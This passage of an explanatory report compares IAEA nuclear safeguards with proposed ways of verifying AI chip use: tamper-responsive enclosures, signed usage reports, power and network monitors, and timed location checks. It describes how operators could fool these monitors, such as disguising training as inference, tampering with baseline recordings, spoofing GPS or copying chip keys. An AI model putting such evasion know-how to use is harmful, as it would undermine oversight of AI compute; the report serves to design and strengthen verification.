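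Data cables also have to cross the wall. Anyone outside could read or alter what they carry, so the device would need to encrypt it. Petrie and Aarne estimate the burden for an Nvidia H100 by assuming that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte and comparing this with the 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations that the chip can perform each second:

share of computing power = bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

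| Connection to encrypt | Data per second | Share of the chip's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| To the server and wider network (PCIe) | 128 GB | about 0.5% |
| To neighbouring AI chips (NVLink) | 900 GB | about 3% |
| To the chip's own memory | 3,000 GB | about 11% |

These estimates are rough, and dedicated circuits could reduce the burden, but they show why the chip's memory should be inside the enclosure. They are also a reason to put neighbouring chips in the same enclosure, because data moving between them would then stay inside it, and only the slower connections to the rest of the data centre would need encryption.

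### Size and repairs

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also favours larger enclosures, at least for systems that make chips depend on a licence, because the AI models most in need of governance run on many chips at once. That makes a group of chips, or "pod", a more natural unit than a single chip. Larger enclosures are probably also quicker to design, since they don't have to fit tightly around a particular chip.

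However, an enclosure also makes everything inside it difficult to repair. If technicians need to open one eight-chip server in twenty each year, as in the earlier example, an enclosure around nine such servers (72 chips) would have a 37% chance of needing a repair within one year and a 75% chance within three. If nobody could open it without triggering the tamper response, a faulty cable could put 72 expensive chips out of use.

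One answer is to include spare chips and keep the group running when a few fail. Petrie and Aarne think this would be easier in Nvidia's NVL72, a rack in which 72 chips connect through central switches, than in Google's grid of chips, where one failure disrupts the routes between the others. But the owner would have to buy the spares upfront, whereas an ordinary data centre can replace chips as they fail.

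To allow for repairs, the IAEA made the protected part of its newer cameras small. According to the IAEA handbook, a sealed core holds all the sensitive parts and data, and other people can replace parts outside it without compromising the data. A server could similarly have its fans and power supplies outside the enclosure, where technicians could reach them. The enclosure would then be opened less often, but this would not help when the AI chip itself failed.

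### The cost of a false alarm

When an EOSS erases its keys by mistake, the IAEA loses a seal worth a few thousand dollars and some of an inspector's time, whereas the same error in a flexHEG with a permanent shutdown would make the owner's chip unusable.

A data centre might hold 100,000 chips, each in its own enclosure and worth an assumed $30,000. If one enclosure in a thousand went off by mistake every year, the owner would lose 100 chips, or $3 million, a year. Of the prototype Puck seals described earlier, one in 83 changed colour without any tampering. At that rate, the owner would lose about 1,200 chips, worth $36 million. A finished product should be far more reliable than an early seal prototype, but it would also have to survive years of heat, vibration and maintenance.

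A cooling failure might also set off many false alarms at once, because the temperature could rise quickly in many enclosures and sensors designed to detect heat attacks might register each rise as a break-in. With 72 chips in each enclosure, a single false alarm would destroy about $2.2 million worth of chips. A disgruntled technician could deliberately cause the same damage by drilling into an enclosure.

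Operators would therefore want less sensitive sensors, which would make a real attack harder to detect. A milder response, such as erasing only the device's keys, would reduce the losses. The owner would keep the hardware, but no one could verify the device's reports about itself until someone had inspected it and, if the design allowed, certified a new key. That seems much better than destroying the chip if the goal is to verify past use, but it may not be enough to enforce a rule about future use, since an attacker who wanted only the computing power might not need the old keys.

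The enclosure also has to be affordable. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept a cost increase of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong support from those in charge. On a $30,000 chip, 1–2% is $300 to $600, less than the price of one EOSS, which doesn't have to provide cooling or encrypt high-speed data. Sharing an enclosure among several chips would spread the cost but increase the loss from each false alarm.

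### How far the designs have got

Tamper-responsive enclosures already exist for smaller devices. Petrie and Aarne count four products, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken these, although researchers did break an older IBM device. That record is only moderately reassuring. bunniestudios' *Evaluating Precursor's Hardware Security*, about a handheld device, warns against treating a lack of known attacks as proof of strong security. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device.

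The full flexHEG for AI chips is still a proposal. By April 2025, a prototype measured a chip's power use in detail, which could supply some of the data for a guarantee processor. *Verification for International AI Governance* called flexHEGs "more speculative" than the protected modes already available in commercial chips, but it also notes that Nvidia did not design the protected mode in its Hopper chips, such as the H100, to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

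At least one company, TamperSec, is trying to make a secure enclosure for AI chips. In a recruitment notice on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h writes that its product prevents changes to the chips even at the scale of nanometres. The notice advertises for an engineer to design and prototype the tamper-detection parts, which suggests that the product was still under development.

Researchers have tested the destructive part of a tamper response on its own. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a 2025 BSides Las Vegas talk, reported eight trials of small explosive charges on an older model of Nvidia data-centre GPU. Four destroyed the chip and one knocked it loose. The other three left it intact or had little or no clear effect. The speaker considered the method suitable for immediate use, but left a safe container, transport certification and integration with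 tamper sensors for future work. Owners would also need permits and trained staff. The trials did not test whether a complete system would detonate only when it should.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposed relying less on the enclosure. Thousands of small "security blocks" inside the chip would each check for a valid licence, so an attacker who got through the enclosure would still have to defeat a great many circuits. The blocks use standard circuit components, but a manufacturer would have to build them into new chips.

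Petrie and Aarne estimate that integrated changes would take one to four years to reach all the leading designs, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of use at the frontier of AI development. If manufacturers started at the end of 2026, the new chips would replace the old ones 3.7 to 7.9 years later, between about September 2030 and November 2034.

A simpler enclosure could be ready sooner. In the same report, Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing tamper-evident methods to data-centre chips would take 2 to 10 person-years, and that the result could be deployed in one to three years. They recommend starting there, and expect companies to develop tamper resistance anyway to protect their models from theft. They estimate that the complete flexHEG programme would cost between $10 million and $100 million, and they wanted it ready for large-scale use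 by 2027.

Independent testing is at an early stage. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets out an 18-month project on two servers with eight H100s each. A government-funded institute will choose the attacks, including physical tampering, without showing Lucid its plan in advance, and the results will be published even if the defences fail. Lucid's system combines several monitoring devices and does not depend on a flexHEG enclosure. The company says nobody has yet solved how to scale up from two servers to 100,000 chips. It also cites an Amodo status review that rates physical security and audits for AI verification as "not on track".

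### Using the building as the enclosure

The largest possible enclosure is the data centre itself. It avoids most of the problems with heat, cables and repairs, because technicians can work inside it and the chips need no new walls. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes facilities with strict internal divisions and one-way data links. RAND says operators could build them today with proven technology, although limited connections, fixed software and restricted access would make them unsuitable for many uses.

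RAND's design protects AI models and data from theft. A foreign inspector would also worry that the building's owner might tamper with the equipment. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes adding monitoring equipment to existing chips, in principle using off-the-shelf parts. It requires physical security, with guards, access controls and inspections to ensure that the devices are correctly wired and installed. Inspectors would not have to look inside the chips.

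This approach replaces some of the engineering with continuous human work, and it needs a reliable record of who entered the building and what they did there. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes linking the chips' signed messages to tamper-evident cameras and access logs, so that outside auditors could check the hardware and the building together.

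## Cameras and unattended sensors compared with reports of how chips are used

Seals and enclosures work best on things that stay shut. But fuel has to move through a nuclear plant and chips have to compute, so inspectors also need a record of what happened while they were away. The IAEA uses cameras and radiation sensors placed around the material to get this record. The closest proposal for chips is usage attestation, in which a chip signs a report of its own work. This evidence comes from the device being monitored, and in 2026 several researchers looked for ways to check it from outside the device.

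### How the IAEA sets up its cameras

Cameras are most useful in places with little activity. In a spent fuel pond, few ordinary activities look like the removal of fuel, so a real removal is easier to spot. According to the IAEA handbook, a typical installation has two or more cameras that together cover the whole storage area.

The cameras take still pictures, and the interval between them has to be much shorter than the fastest possible removal. At least two pictures should show the item moving, because one picture of a cask in the middle of a room doesn't show which way it is going. If a crane needs 12 minutes to carry a cask from the pond to the door, taking a picture every five minutes will always show it moving at least twice, while taking one every ten minutes might show it only once.

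The IAEA's *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7* gives intervals between pictures that range from one second to ten minutes or more. Enrichment plants need frequent pictures, but storage sites need fewer because moving material there requires a crane, which is slow. Still pictures use less battery power than film and are easier to review. One older camera could hold up to 150,000 images on a memory card, enough for about 17 months at one picture every five minutes but less than two days at one per second.

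Some cameras take a picture when the scene changes, and others when a neutron detector or an electronic seal sends a signal. A camera linked to a neutron detector can photograph the number on a container at the moment plutonium arrives at a measuring station.

The IAEA's next generation surveillance system, which it planned to phase in between 2012 and 2020, can take one picture a second. One camera can record four views at once, and with a fisheye lens it covers more than 180 degrees, so it can replace several older ones. The camera signs its images so that inspectors can detect later changes, and encrypts them to prevent outsiders from viewing them. Other inspectorates can check the signatures with a public key, which makes it easier for the IAEA to share a camera with a state or a regional authority.

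A valid signature does not show that the scene was real. A thief could hang a photograph of a full storage pond in front of the lens, and the camera would sign a picture of the photograph. In 2011 the IAEA was developing a laser rangefinder to counter this kind of tampering. Cameras also can't take useful pictures if the lights fail, so the agency has battery-powered lamps as a backup. Where material is hard to reach, the agency often covers a likely removal route with two devices that don't share a weakness, such as a seal and a camera.

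Software picks out the images that show movement, and inspectors compare them with the work that the operator reported.

### Measuring neutrons and heat

A camera can't distinguish plutonium powder from any other powder, but a neutron detector can help. Plutonium constantly emits neutrons, many of which pass through the walls of its container. The detector slows them in plastic or a similar material, then captures some in a tube of helium-3 gas. Each captured neutron produces a small electrical pulse.

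The plutonium inventory monitoring system has 142 of these detectors at fixed points around an area where a plant processes plutonium powder. Their combined counts show roughly where the plutonium is. When powder moves from one workstation to another, the counts should fall near the first and rise near the second. If powder leaves the area, the total count should drop. Inspectors can follow these changes almost as they happen, and after the plant cleans out its equipment, they can measure the plutonium that remains inside.

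The IAEA handbook claims that the system will detect any change in the amount of plutonium being processed. In practice there must be some limit to how small a change it can detect, because neutron counts vary randomly even when nothing moves. Still, a plant operator can't stop plutonium from emitting neutrons, so to lower the count he would have to shield the plutonium, remove it or interfere with the detectors.

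For research reactors, the IAEA has a monitor that measures the flow and temperature of the cooling water. The heat output follows from simple physics:

heat output = mass of water per second × heat capacity of water × rise in temperature

If 100 kg of water passes through the reactor each second and warms by 10°C, the reactor produces about 4.2 megawatts. An operator who had declared 3 megawatts would have to explain the difference, since a reactor running above its declared power may have produced undeclared plutonium. The measurement does not show whether it did, so an inspector would need to look at what was in the reactor.

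### Sending the data and checking where it came from

The IAEA has routinely collected data remotely since 1997. A remote system stores its readings on site and sends them over an encrypted connection to Vienna or a regional office. Before installing an unattended system, staff test it with simulated signals for at least 90 days, about as long as it must run between visits.

Every night, the data centre in Vienna collects "state of health" messages from the equipment, including temperatures, battery levels, faults and signs of tampering. Technicians normally review them each day and can often fix a problem remotely, while inspectors review the images and measurements over a period of weeks. The health messages also need protection, because a thief who learned that a camera's backup battery had failed would know that cutting the main power would disable the camera.

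A reading is trustworthy only if it came from the right instrument, has not been altered, and was taken at the time claimed. A digital signature verifies the first two conditions. To verify the third, the instrument includes a counter or a time in the data it signs, so that nobody can hide a movement of material by replaying earlier readings that show none.

The 142 neutron detectors raise a further difficulty because they belong to the plant operator, who shares their data with the inspectors. The IAEA handbook mentions measures to authenticate the results but doesn't describe those measures. They have to protect the whole path from the detector onwards. If the operator could change a detector's output before the equipment signed it, inspectors would receive a false measurement with a valid signature. An inspector could test for this by placing a neutron source of known strength near a detector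 and checking the count. She could also seal the cabinets and cable enclosures, as the IAEA does to protect signals from its own equipment.

The operator's declarations also need signatures and timestamps. Otherwise he could later deny making a declaration, or change it after learning what the instruments had recorded.

### How usage attestation would work

Usage attestation combines a declaration and a measurement in one device. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe the main parts, which would work together roughly as follows:

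1. When the chip starts, a hardware root of trust checks its firmware. The root of trust is a small, fixed part of the chip that the owner cannot reprogram. It confirms that the manufacturer signed the firmware and records a short digital fingerprint of it, which engineers call a measurement.
2. While the chip runs, meters count clock cycles or some other indicator of how much it computes. Ideally this happens in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the rest of the system can't read or alter.
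3. The chip signs the fingerprint and the meter readings with its private key and sends out the report.
4. A verifier checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with those of approved firmware, and compares the readings with the work that the owner declared.

Much of the technology for reporting how chips are used already exists. Besides having the built-in key and signed reports described earlier, Nvidia's H100 verifies signed firmware when it starts up, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). But the signed reports don't include a trustworthy total of the work the chip has done, so manufacturers would still have to add secure meters.

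O'Gara and colleagues distinguish three aims. Compute accounting measures how much computing took place. Workload classification separates AI from other work, or training a model from using it (inference). Detailed workload verification would establish facts about a model or its data, such as whether the developer ran a certain safety test. The 2025 text of the US Chip Security Act also mentions workload verification. As of April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed the use of trusted execution environments on AI chips for workload verification as needing research and development.

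### Adding up the operations

Compute accounting has attracted interest because training a leading AI model takes a very large number of operations. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, for example.

A verifier could estimate what a data centre had done from the number of chips, their peak speed, the time, and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they achieved:

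operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and runs them at 40% utilisation for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds). The total is about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. If 5% of the chips send no reports, about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations are unexplained.

This assumes that the 500 chips that sent no reports ran at the same rate as the others. At full speed, they could have performed 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations, which a cautious verifier would use as their upper limit.

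The gap resembles the "material unaccounted for" in a nuclear plant, and its importance depends on the limit the rule sets. About 64 data centres would each have to hide 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations to reach a limit of 10²⁶, but the gap at just one would exceed a limit of 10²⁴. Any such limit would also need revising, because training a dangerous model takes less computing as methods improve. Scher and Thiergart list this progress among the main difficulties in verifying an AI agreement.

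The sum also covers only the chips on the verifier's list, so chips she does not know about leave no gap in it. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an owner might report selectively or spread one training run across several data centres so that no single total looked suspicious.

Even a complete total of operations doesn't show what they were used for, because the same 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations could train a new model, answer customers' questions or simulate the weather.

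### Training transcripts

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit suggested a way to learn more about how a chip had been used. During training, a developer would save snapshots of the model's weights, the numbers it adjusts as it learns, as part of a "training transcript". A verifier could start from one snapshot, repeat the next stage of training with the declared code and data, and check whether the result matched the following snapshot.

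The verifier would not have to repeat the whole run. If the developer saved a snapshot every hour for 90 days, there would be 2,160 stages to choose from. If the developer had faked one stage in ten, the verifier could repeat 22 stages chosen at random, about 1% of the computing, and have roughly a 90% chance of picking at least one fake.

This check works only if the person repeating the calculation can spot a fake. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists code and data designed to fool a partial re-run as an unsolved problem. Chips can also produce slightly different results from the same calculation, so the verifier has to decide how large a difference to accept. Rival states would need a data centre that both trusted, because the side being checked would have to hand over valuable code and data.

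A transcript covers only the training that the developer declares. To rule out a secret run, the verifier would still have to show that the declared work used nearly all the available computing power.

### Why a signed report is weaker than an outside sensor

A neutron detector is separate from the plutonium it measures, and the plutonium emits neutrons whether or not anyone wants to report it. With usage attestation, the same chip runs the computation, measures it and holds the key that signs the report. The owner keeps the chip in his own building and chooses its software, and the manufacturer may be subject to the laws of one of the parties.

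Even without stealing the key, the owner could falsify a report by corrupting the meter so that the chip signs the wrong number. This is much like putting a photograph in front of a camera, except that inspectors can look at a camera's surroundings but can't easily look inside a working chip.

The difference is smaller for nuclear equipment that the operator owns, such as the plutonium monitor. But the neutrons it measures are closely linked to the substance that inspectors worry about. A chip contains no equivalent substance, and a forbidden training run uses mostly the same multiplications and additions as a permitted one.

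One reply is to also put sensors outside the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats devices that read network traffic and devices that measure power as two layers of verification, largely independent of the chips' own security features. Anyone cheating would then have to make the chips' reports, the network traffic and the power use consistent with one another.

### Monitoring traffic between chips

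When many chips train a model together, they repeatedly exchange corrections to its weights, called gradients. A network tap is a device that copies the data passing between chips so that a verifier can compare it with the declared work. If the chips encrypted their traffic, the tap would also need the keys. Both sides would vet the design. Some versions could fit onto existing chips, but the most thorough would need new hardware beside them. In 2025, researchers had not yet worked out how to prove from the traffic that a cluster ran only what its owner claimed.

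Limiting the traffic between chips may be easier than interpreting it. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to the outside. The slow connection would carry text easily but make it hard to send gradients.

Suppose the connection carries 10 megabytes per second. A group that produced 100,000 words or word fragments per second, at about four bytes each, would need only 0.4 megabytes per second. Training a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, would produce 200 gigabytes of gradients at every exchange. Sending them would take about five and a half hours, whereas a large training run normally completes a step about once a second.

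Training methods that exchange data less often would weaken the limit, and O'Gara and colleagues expect these methods to improve. They also point out that a few compromised devices could carry averaged gradients between groups. A cheater might then need to break into only a few devices, whereas falsifying the usage reports for a whole cluster could require breaking into every chip.

### Measuring power from outside

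Nvidia's chips already provide readings of their power use, temperature, memory use and data traffic. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine such readings, taken once a second, to detect training without seeing code, weights or data. Their classifier was right about 98% of the time, but it caught only 43% of the best-disguised training. A bigger weakness is that the operator's own software collects the readings, so the operator could make them up, or replay readings recorded during permitted work while the chip did something else.

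In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping a coil around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip. The coil senses changes in the current without relying on the chip's software. They recorded 930 five-second samples of 17 language models and 25 other activities, including an idle chip. A classifier used these samples to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's weights.

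They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. For each disguise, they tested a classifier that had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training in three cases and 48–88% in the fourth, in which the chip made short updates to a small part of the model between long stretches of inference. A separate rule for detecting the dip raised the fourth figure to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%.

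Classifiers like these look for training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead tested whether the current looked like the work the operator had declared. The verifier first records permitted work and then flags anything different, without having to predict how someone might cheat. In a test on one H200 with a small model, the method caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, with a typical delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

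At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips and a separate alarm on each would have about 27,000 false alarms a day, which is far too many. The test was too short to establish the real rate, but a practical system would need a much lower one, or some way of combining the signals.

The method also depends on nobody tampering with the first recording. Kimpson found that adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm level completely hid one kind of disguised training. The tampering would have gone unnoticed, because the monitor raised no alarms during permitted work. A verifier would therefore have to supervise the recording and later run her own training to check that the alarm still worked. Inspectors could test a neutron detector with a known source for the same reason.

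An alarm in this system means only that the chip did something undeclared. Non-AI work set off the alarm almost continuously. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in IAEA safeguards, which gives inspectors a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a violation.

### One meter for the whole building

A coil on every chip would be expensive and would need constant access to the servers. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) considers a single meter on the power supply to a data centre. During large-scale training, power use rises while the chips calculate and falls while they exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second, so a meter that takes two readings a second can detect it.

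In their simulations, the method detected undisguised training in at least 96% of five-minute samples, with false alarms in 1% of samples without training. Of the eight disguises they tested, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step worked well. It hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute samples, but over a full day the meter still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Small training experiments suggested that the disguise would also require 1.9 to 3.7 times as much computing to train an equally good model.

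These results are encouraging, but the power data came from a mathematical model rather than a real data centre. The meter also detects a regular cycle regardless of its cause, so other equipment with a similar cycle could set it off, and training without such a cycle might go undetected.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same researchers, examines how power draw can also put a limit on how much computing took place. This method is the closest match to the IAEA's reactor monitor, since both compare a physical total with a declared one. It is imprecise because different programs do different amounts of computing with the same electricity. If a verifier expects the declared work of 10,000 chips to use 10 megawatts, but her estimate could be wrong by 10%, then one megawatt could be supporting secret work, as much as 1,000 of the chips would normally use. According to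 Kimpson, the limit becomes much tighter if the verifier can re-run the declared work and measure the power it uses.

Outside sensors thus restore some of the independence that a self-reporting chip lacks, but someone has to install them, protect them and make sure that no other cable feeds the building. Gargiulo and Kulp think a regulator using their probe would probably have to monitor it on site continuously, whereas usage attestation was attractive mainly because nobody would have to be there.

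### Keeping secrets on both sides

Nuclear plants have commercial secrets, and states won't accept cameras that reveal them. The IAEA encrypts the data it transmits, treats it as confidential, and accepts that a state has the right to know what kind of information is leaving the country. Some instruments also send very little data. For example, one monitor for enrichment plants measures the uranium gas continuously but sends inspectors only fault reports and a yes-or-no answer on whether the gas is low-enriched.

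The IAEA also withholds some information from the operator. An operator who knew an instrument's exact readings and its accuracy could take a little material at a time and adjust his declarations to stay within the margin of error. The agency may therefore withhold the readings until it has recalibrated the instrument. It also protects the settings that trigger its cameras.

AI companies have at least as much to hide, since a competitor who copied a model's weights would have the whole model. Reports from chips could help by revealing only totals. Petrie and colleagues propose combining the detailed records of many chips into a single statement, such as "this model took fewer than X operations to train."

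Outside sensors are not automatically more private. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used physical signals from chips to work out the structure and weights of AI models. A probe that takes millions of readings a second might therefore collect more than its owner needs. Their classifier worked almost as well with 1/256 as many readings, so a slower probe might be enough. A meter on the whole building that takes two readings a second should reveal even less.

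The verifier would keep some information secret, as the IAEA does. None of the disguises in Kimpson's test was adapted to the detector, but an operator who could see the detector's scores might keep adjusting the training until the alarm stopped. That is a good reason to hide the scores from the operator. Yet a company or a rival state would be reluctant to accept accusations based on a device it wasn't allowed to examine. The two sides could agree to inspect the design together while the verifier keeps only the alarm settings secret, though the operator could still learn something about those settings each time an inspector came to investigate.

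## Checking where a chip is by timing its replies

Nuclear material often travels between plants, sometimes in different countries, and the IAEA can check a container when it leaves and when it arrives. Chips also travel, but once a chip is running and connected to a network, a distant computer can send it a message and time the reply. The delay sets a limit on how far the chip can be from that computer.

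### Following nuclear material between plants

Inspectors can seal a container before it leaves one plant and check the seal when it reaches the next. The two plants also report the transfer separately, so the IAEA can compare their figures and investigate any difference. An intact seal may save inspectors from measuring the contents again at the second plant.

Plants ship uranium hexafluoride in large steel cylinders, which they reuse. A common type holds about 2.3 tonnes, which contains roughly 77 kg of uranium-235 at 5% enrichment. The IAEA's significant quantity for low-enriched uranium is 75 kg of uranium-235, so the loss of a single full cylinder could matter.

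Each cylinder has an identifying number, but somebody could copy it onto another cylinder. Inspectors can therefore also use the laser system described earlier, which recognises each cylinder by its surface.

Neither the seal nor the laser records a cylinder's route. If a driver took a sealed cylinder elsewhere for two days before delivering it, it could still pass both checks. This matters little for uranium, as long as nobody opened the cylinder.

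US authorities have followed some chip shipments more directly. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that officials secretly put location trackers in shipments they thought likely to be diverted to China. A tracker can record the whole route, but a smuggler who finds it can throw it away or send it on to the declared address. The tracker also follows only the box or server it is in, and a smuggler can take the chips out of either.

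### GPS and network-based methods

A chip could instead find its own position by GPS, as a phone does. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, puts the accuracy of GPS at about 3 to 100 metres in most cases. But GPS needs a clear satellite signal, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that it works poorly inside data centres.

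GPS is also easy to fool. According to IAPS, someone can transmit false satellite signals with equipment that costs about $200. The chip would then calculate the wrong position and sign it with a valid key.

Topology-based methods work out a device's location from network clues such as nearby mobile phone masts, Wi-Fi transmitters or its internet address. Those that use radio signals can be accurate to about 50 to 500 metres in most cities, though a chip would typically need an added antenna. The owner can interfere with these clues too, for example by moving a Wi-Fi transmitter along with the chips or by sending the chips' traffic through a computer in another country.

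Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a variation in which machines confirm that they are still beside the same neighbours, without revealing their location. This could show that somebody had taken one server out of a group, which an identity key alone can't do. It would not detect a smuggler who moved the whole group together.

### How the timed check works

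Ping-based location verification avoids these problems by relying on the speed of light. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, exchanges messages with the chip as follows:

1. The server generates a new random number, notes the time and sends the number to the chip.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends the result back.
3. The server notes when the reply arrives, and the verifier checks the signature against the chip's public key.
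4. The verifier calculates the greatest distance that the messages could have travelled.

The calculation is:

distance ≤ v × (T − t) ÷ 2

Here T is the total round-trip time, t is the time the chip takes to process and sign the message, and v is the speed of the signal. In optical fibre, v is about 200 km per millisecond, or two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The verifier divides by two because the signal travels both ways.

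The random number has to be new each time, as in the identity check described earlier. Otherwise a smuggler could store signed replies on a computer close to the landmark server.

IAPS notes that the chip could start the exchange instead, which might affect security. For instance, if the calculation used a starting time supplied by the chip, someone could alter the chip's clock to make the journey look shorter. Having the server time both ends of the exchange with its own clock is safer.

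The verifier should set t to the shortest time in which the chip could possibly sign, because each millisecond she subtracts reduces the distance limit by 100 km. If she allows 10 milliseconds for signing and a smuggler finds a way to do it in 4, the chip could be 600 km beyond her limit. Subtracting nothing is safest, but it gives a looser limit.

### A chip said to be in Singapore

A chip's owner might say it is in Singapore, where there is also a landmark server. If the chip's signed reply arrives 5 milliseconds after the server's request, and the verifier subtracts nothing for processing, the chip is at most 200 km/ms × 5 ms ÷ 2 = 500 km from the server.

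Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A chip there could not reply in less than 26 milliseconds, even over a perfectly straight cable. The smuggler could put another computer in Singapore to receive the random number, but that computer would still have to send the number to Shenzhen for the chip to sign.

| Place | Approximate distance from Singapore | Fastest possible reply through fibre |
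|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | 310 km | 3.1 milliseconds |
| Jakarta | 900 km | 9 milliseconds |
| South coast of Hainan, China | 2,000 km | 20 milliseconds |
| Shenzhen, China | 2,600 km | 26 milliseconds |

Signals travel faster through air than through glass, at about 300 km per millisecond, so a chain of radio towers could carry a reply faster than fibre. Even at that speed, a chip that replies in 5 milliseconds could be at most 750 km away. It could not be in Shenzhen, because the fastest possible reply from there would take about 17 milliseconds.

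The reply does not prove that the chip is in Singapore, because Kuala Lumpur is also within 500 km. That may not matter for export controls. IAPS distinguishes locating a chip from showing only that it is not in a restricted country, and thinks a solution to the second problem is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible. A server in Singapore could accept replies that take up to about 19 milliseconds through fibre and still rule out Hainan and the Chinese mainland.

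Places close to China are harder to check. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from the nearest part of the Chinese border, so a server in Hanoi would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to show that a chip was outside China. Even a small delay in the city's network could use up that time.

### Delays, detours and honest owners

An owner can easily delay a reply. If a smuggler in Shenzhen delays the reply to 40 milliseconds, the verifier's upper limit on the chip's distance rises from 2,600 km to 4,000 km. But he can't send a valid reply before the random number arrives, so he can't make the chip look closer than it is.

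This protection is weaker if the verifier tries to work out an exact position. Some methods convert the delays from several servers into estimated distances and find the place that fits them best. The owner could shift this estimate by adding a different delay for each server. Treating each delay only as an upper limit on the chip's distance from that server avoids this, but leaves a larger area where the chip could be.

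A verifier can also misjudge a chip's location by assuming the wrong network speed. IAPS warns about "dark fibre", spare cable that someone can use privately, without the detours and congestion of the public internet. If a verifier assumed that signals covered only 100 km per millisecond, she would place a chip with a 10-millisecond round trip within 500 km. Over a fast private cable, the chip could be almost 1,000 km away.

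Honest owners have the opposite problem, since internet traffic doesn't always take the shortest route. If a server and a chip were both in Singapore but their messages went through Tokyo in both directions, the round trip would cover about 21,200 km and take at least 106 milliseconds. The verifier could conclude only that the chip was within 10,600 km of the server, an area that includes all of China.

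The verifier can deal with temporary congestion by repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply. If congestion slowed nine replies out of ten at random, 50 attempts would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one fast reply. Repetition doesn't help if the traffic always takes the same detour. She then needs a better connection or a landmark server on another network.

One drawback IAPS lists is that the method needs many secure, well-placed landmark servers. Still, IAPS estimates that a software-only system for export controls would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The system would send few messages, since checking 100,000 chips once a day averages about 1.2 checks a second.

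Regular checks could also reveal a change in a chip's reply time. If a chip that normally replied in 4 milliseconds began to take 30, somebody might have moved it, or the data centre might have changed its network provider. IAPS suggests that regulators treat such a change as a reason to investigate.

### What happens if someone copies the key

The timing shows only how far away the private key is, so a smuggler could copy the key to a computer in Singapore and use the chip in Shenzhen.

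He would have to extract the key from every chip he wanted to hide, but the cost might not deter him. If a chip is worth $30,000, as assumed earlier, paying $1,000 for the extraction would add only about 3% to its cost. The timed check therefore depends on making extraction expensive as well as difficult.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose replacing the key with a fingerprint of the hardware. They recognised GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. The idea resembles identifying uranium cylinders by their surfaces.

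A large fleet would be a much harder test. If a method confused two different chips only once in 10,000 comparisons, each chip in a fleet of 100,000 would still match about ten others. A distant verifier also has to measure a chip through the owner's computers and network, whereas an inspector can point her own laser at a cylinder.

### Comparing timed replies with inspections

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the main ways to track chips. Feldgoise told Tavenner that they looked at five categories: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, topology-based methods and timed replies.

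They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also not accurate or verifiable enough. Avellar points out that video inspections are hard to secure because an owner could stage the tour or use AI to fake it.

The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating the cost of physical inspections and timed replies in each and how many diverted chips each method would be expected to detect. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies in any scenario.

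Timed replies might do so well because they cover every site. The $1 million in IAPS's estimate would pay for 100 inspections at an assumed $10,000 each. If there were 1,000 data centres and smugglers had emptied 20 of them, 100 random visits would find two of those on average. Timed replies would do better even if they exposed only three. But BIS would also have to pay for investigating suspicious results, and that cost would grow if many chips failed the test despite being in the right place.

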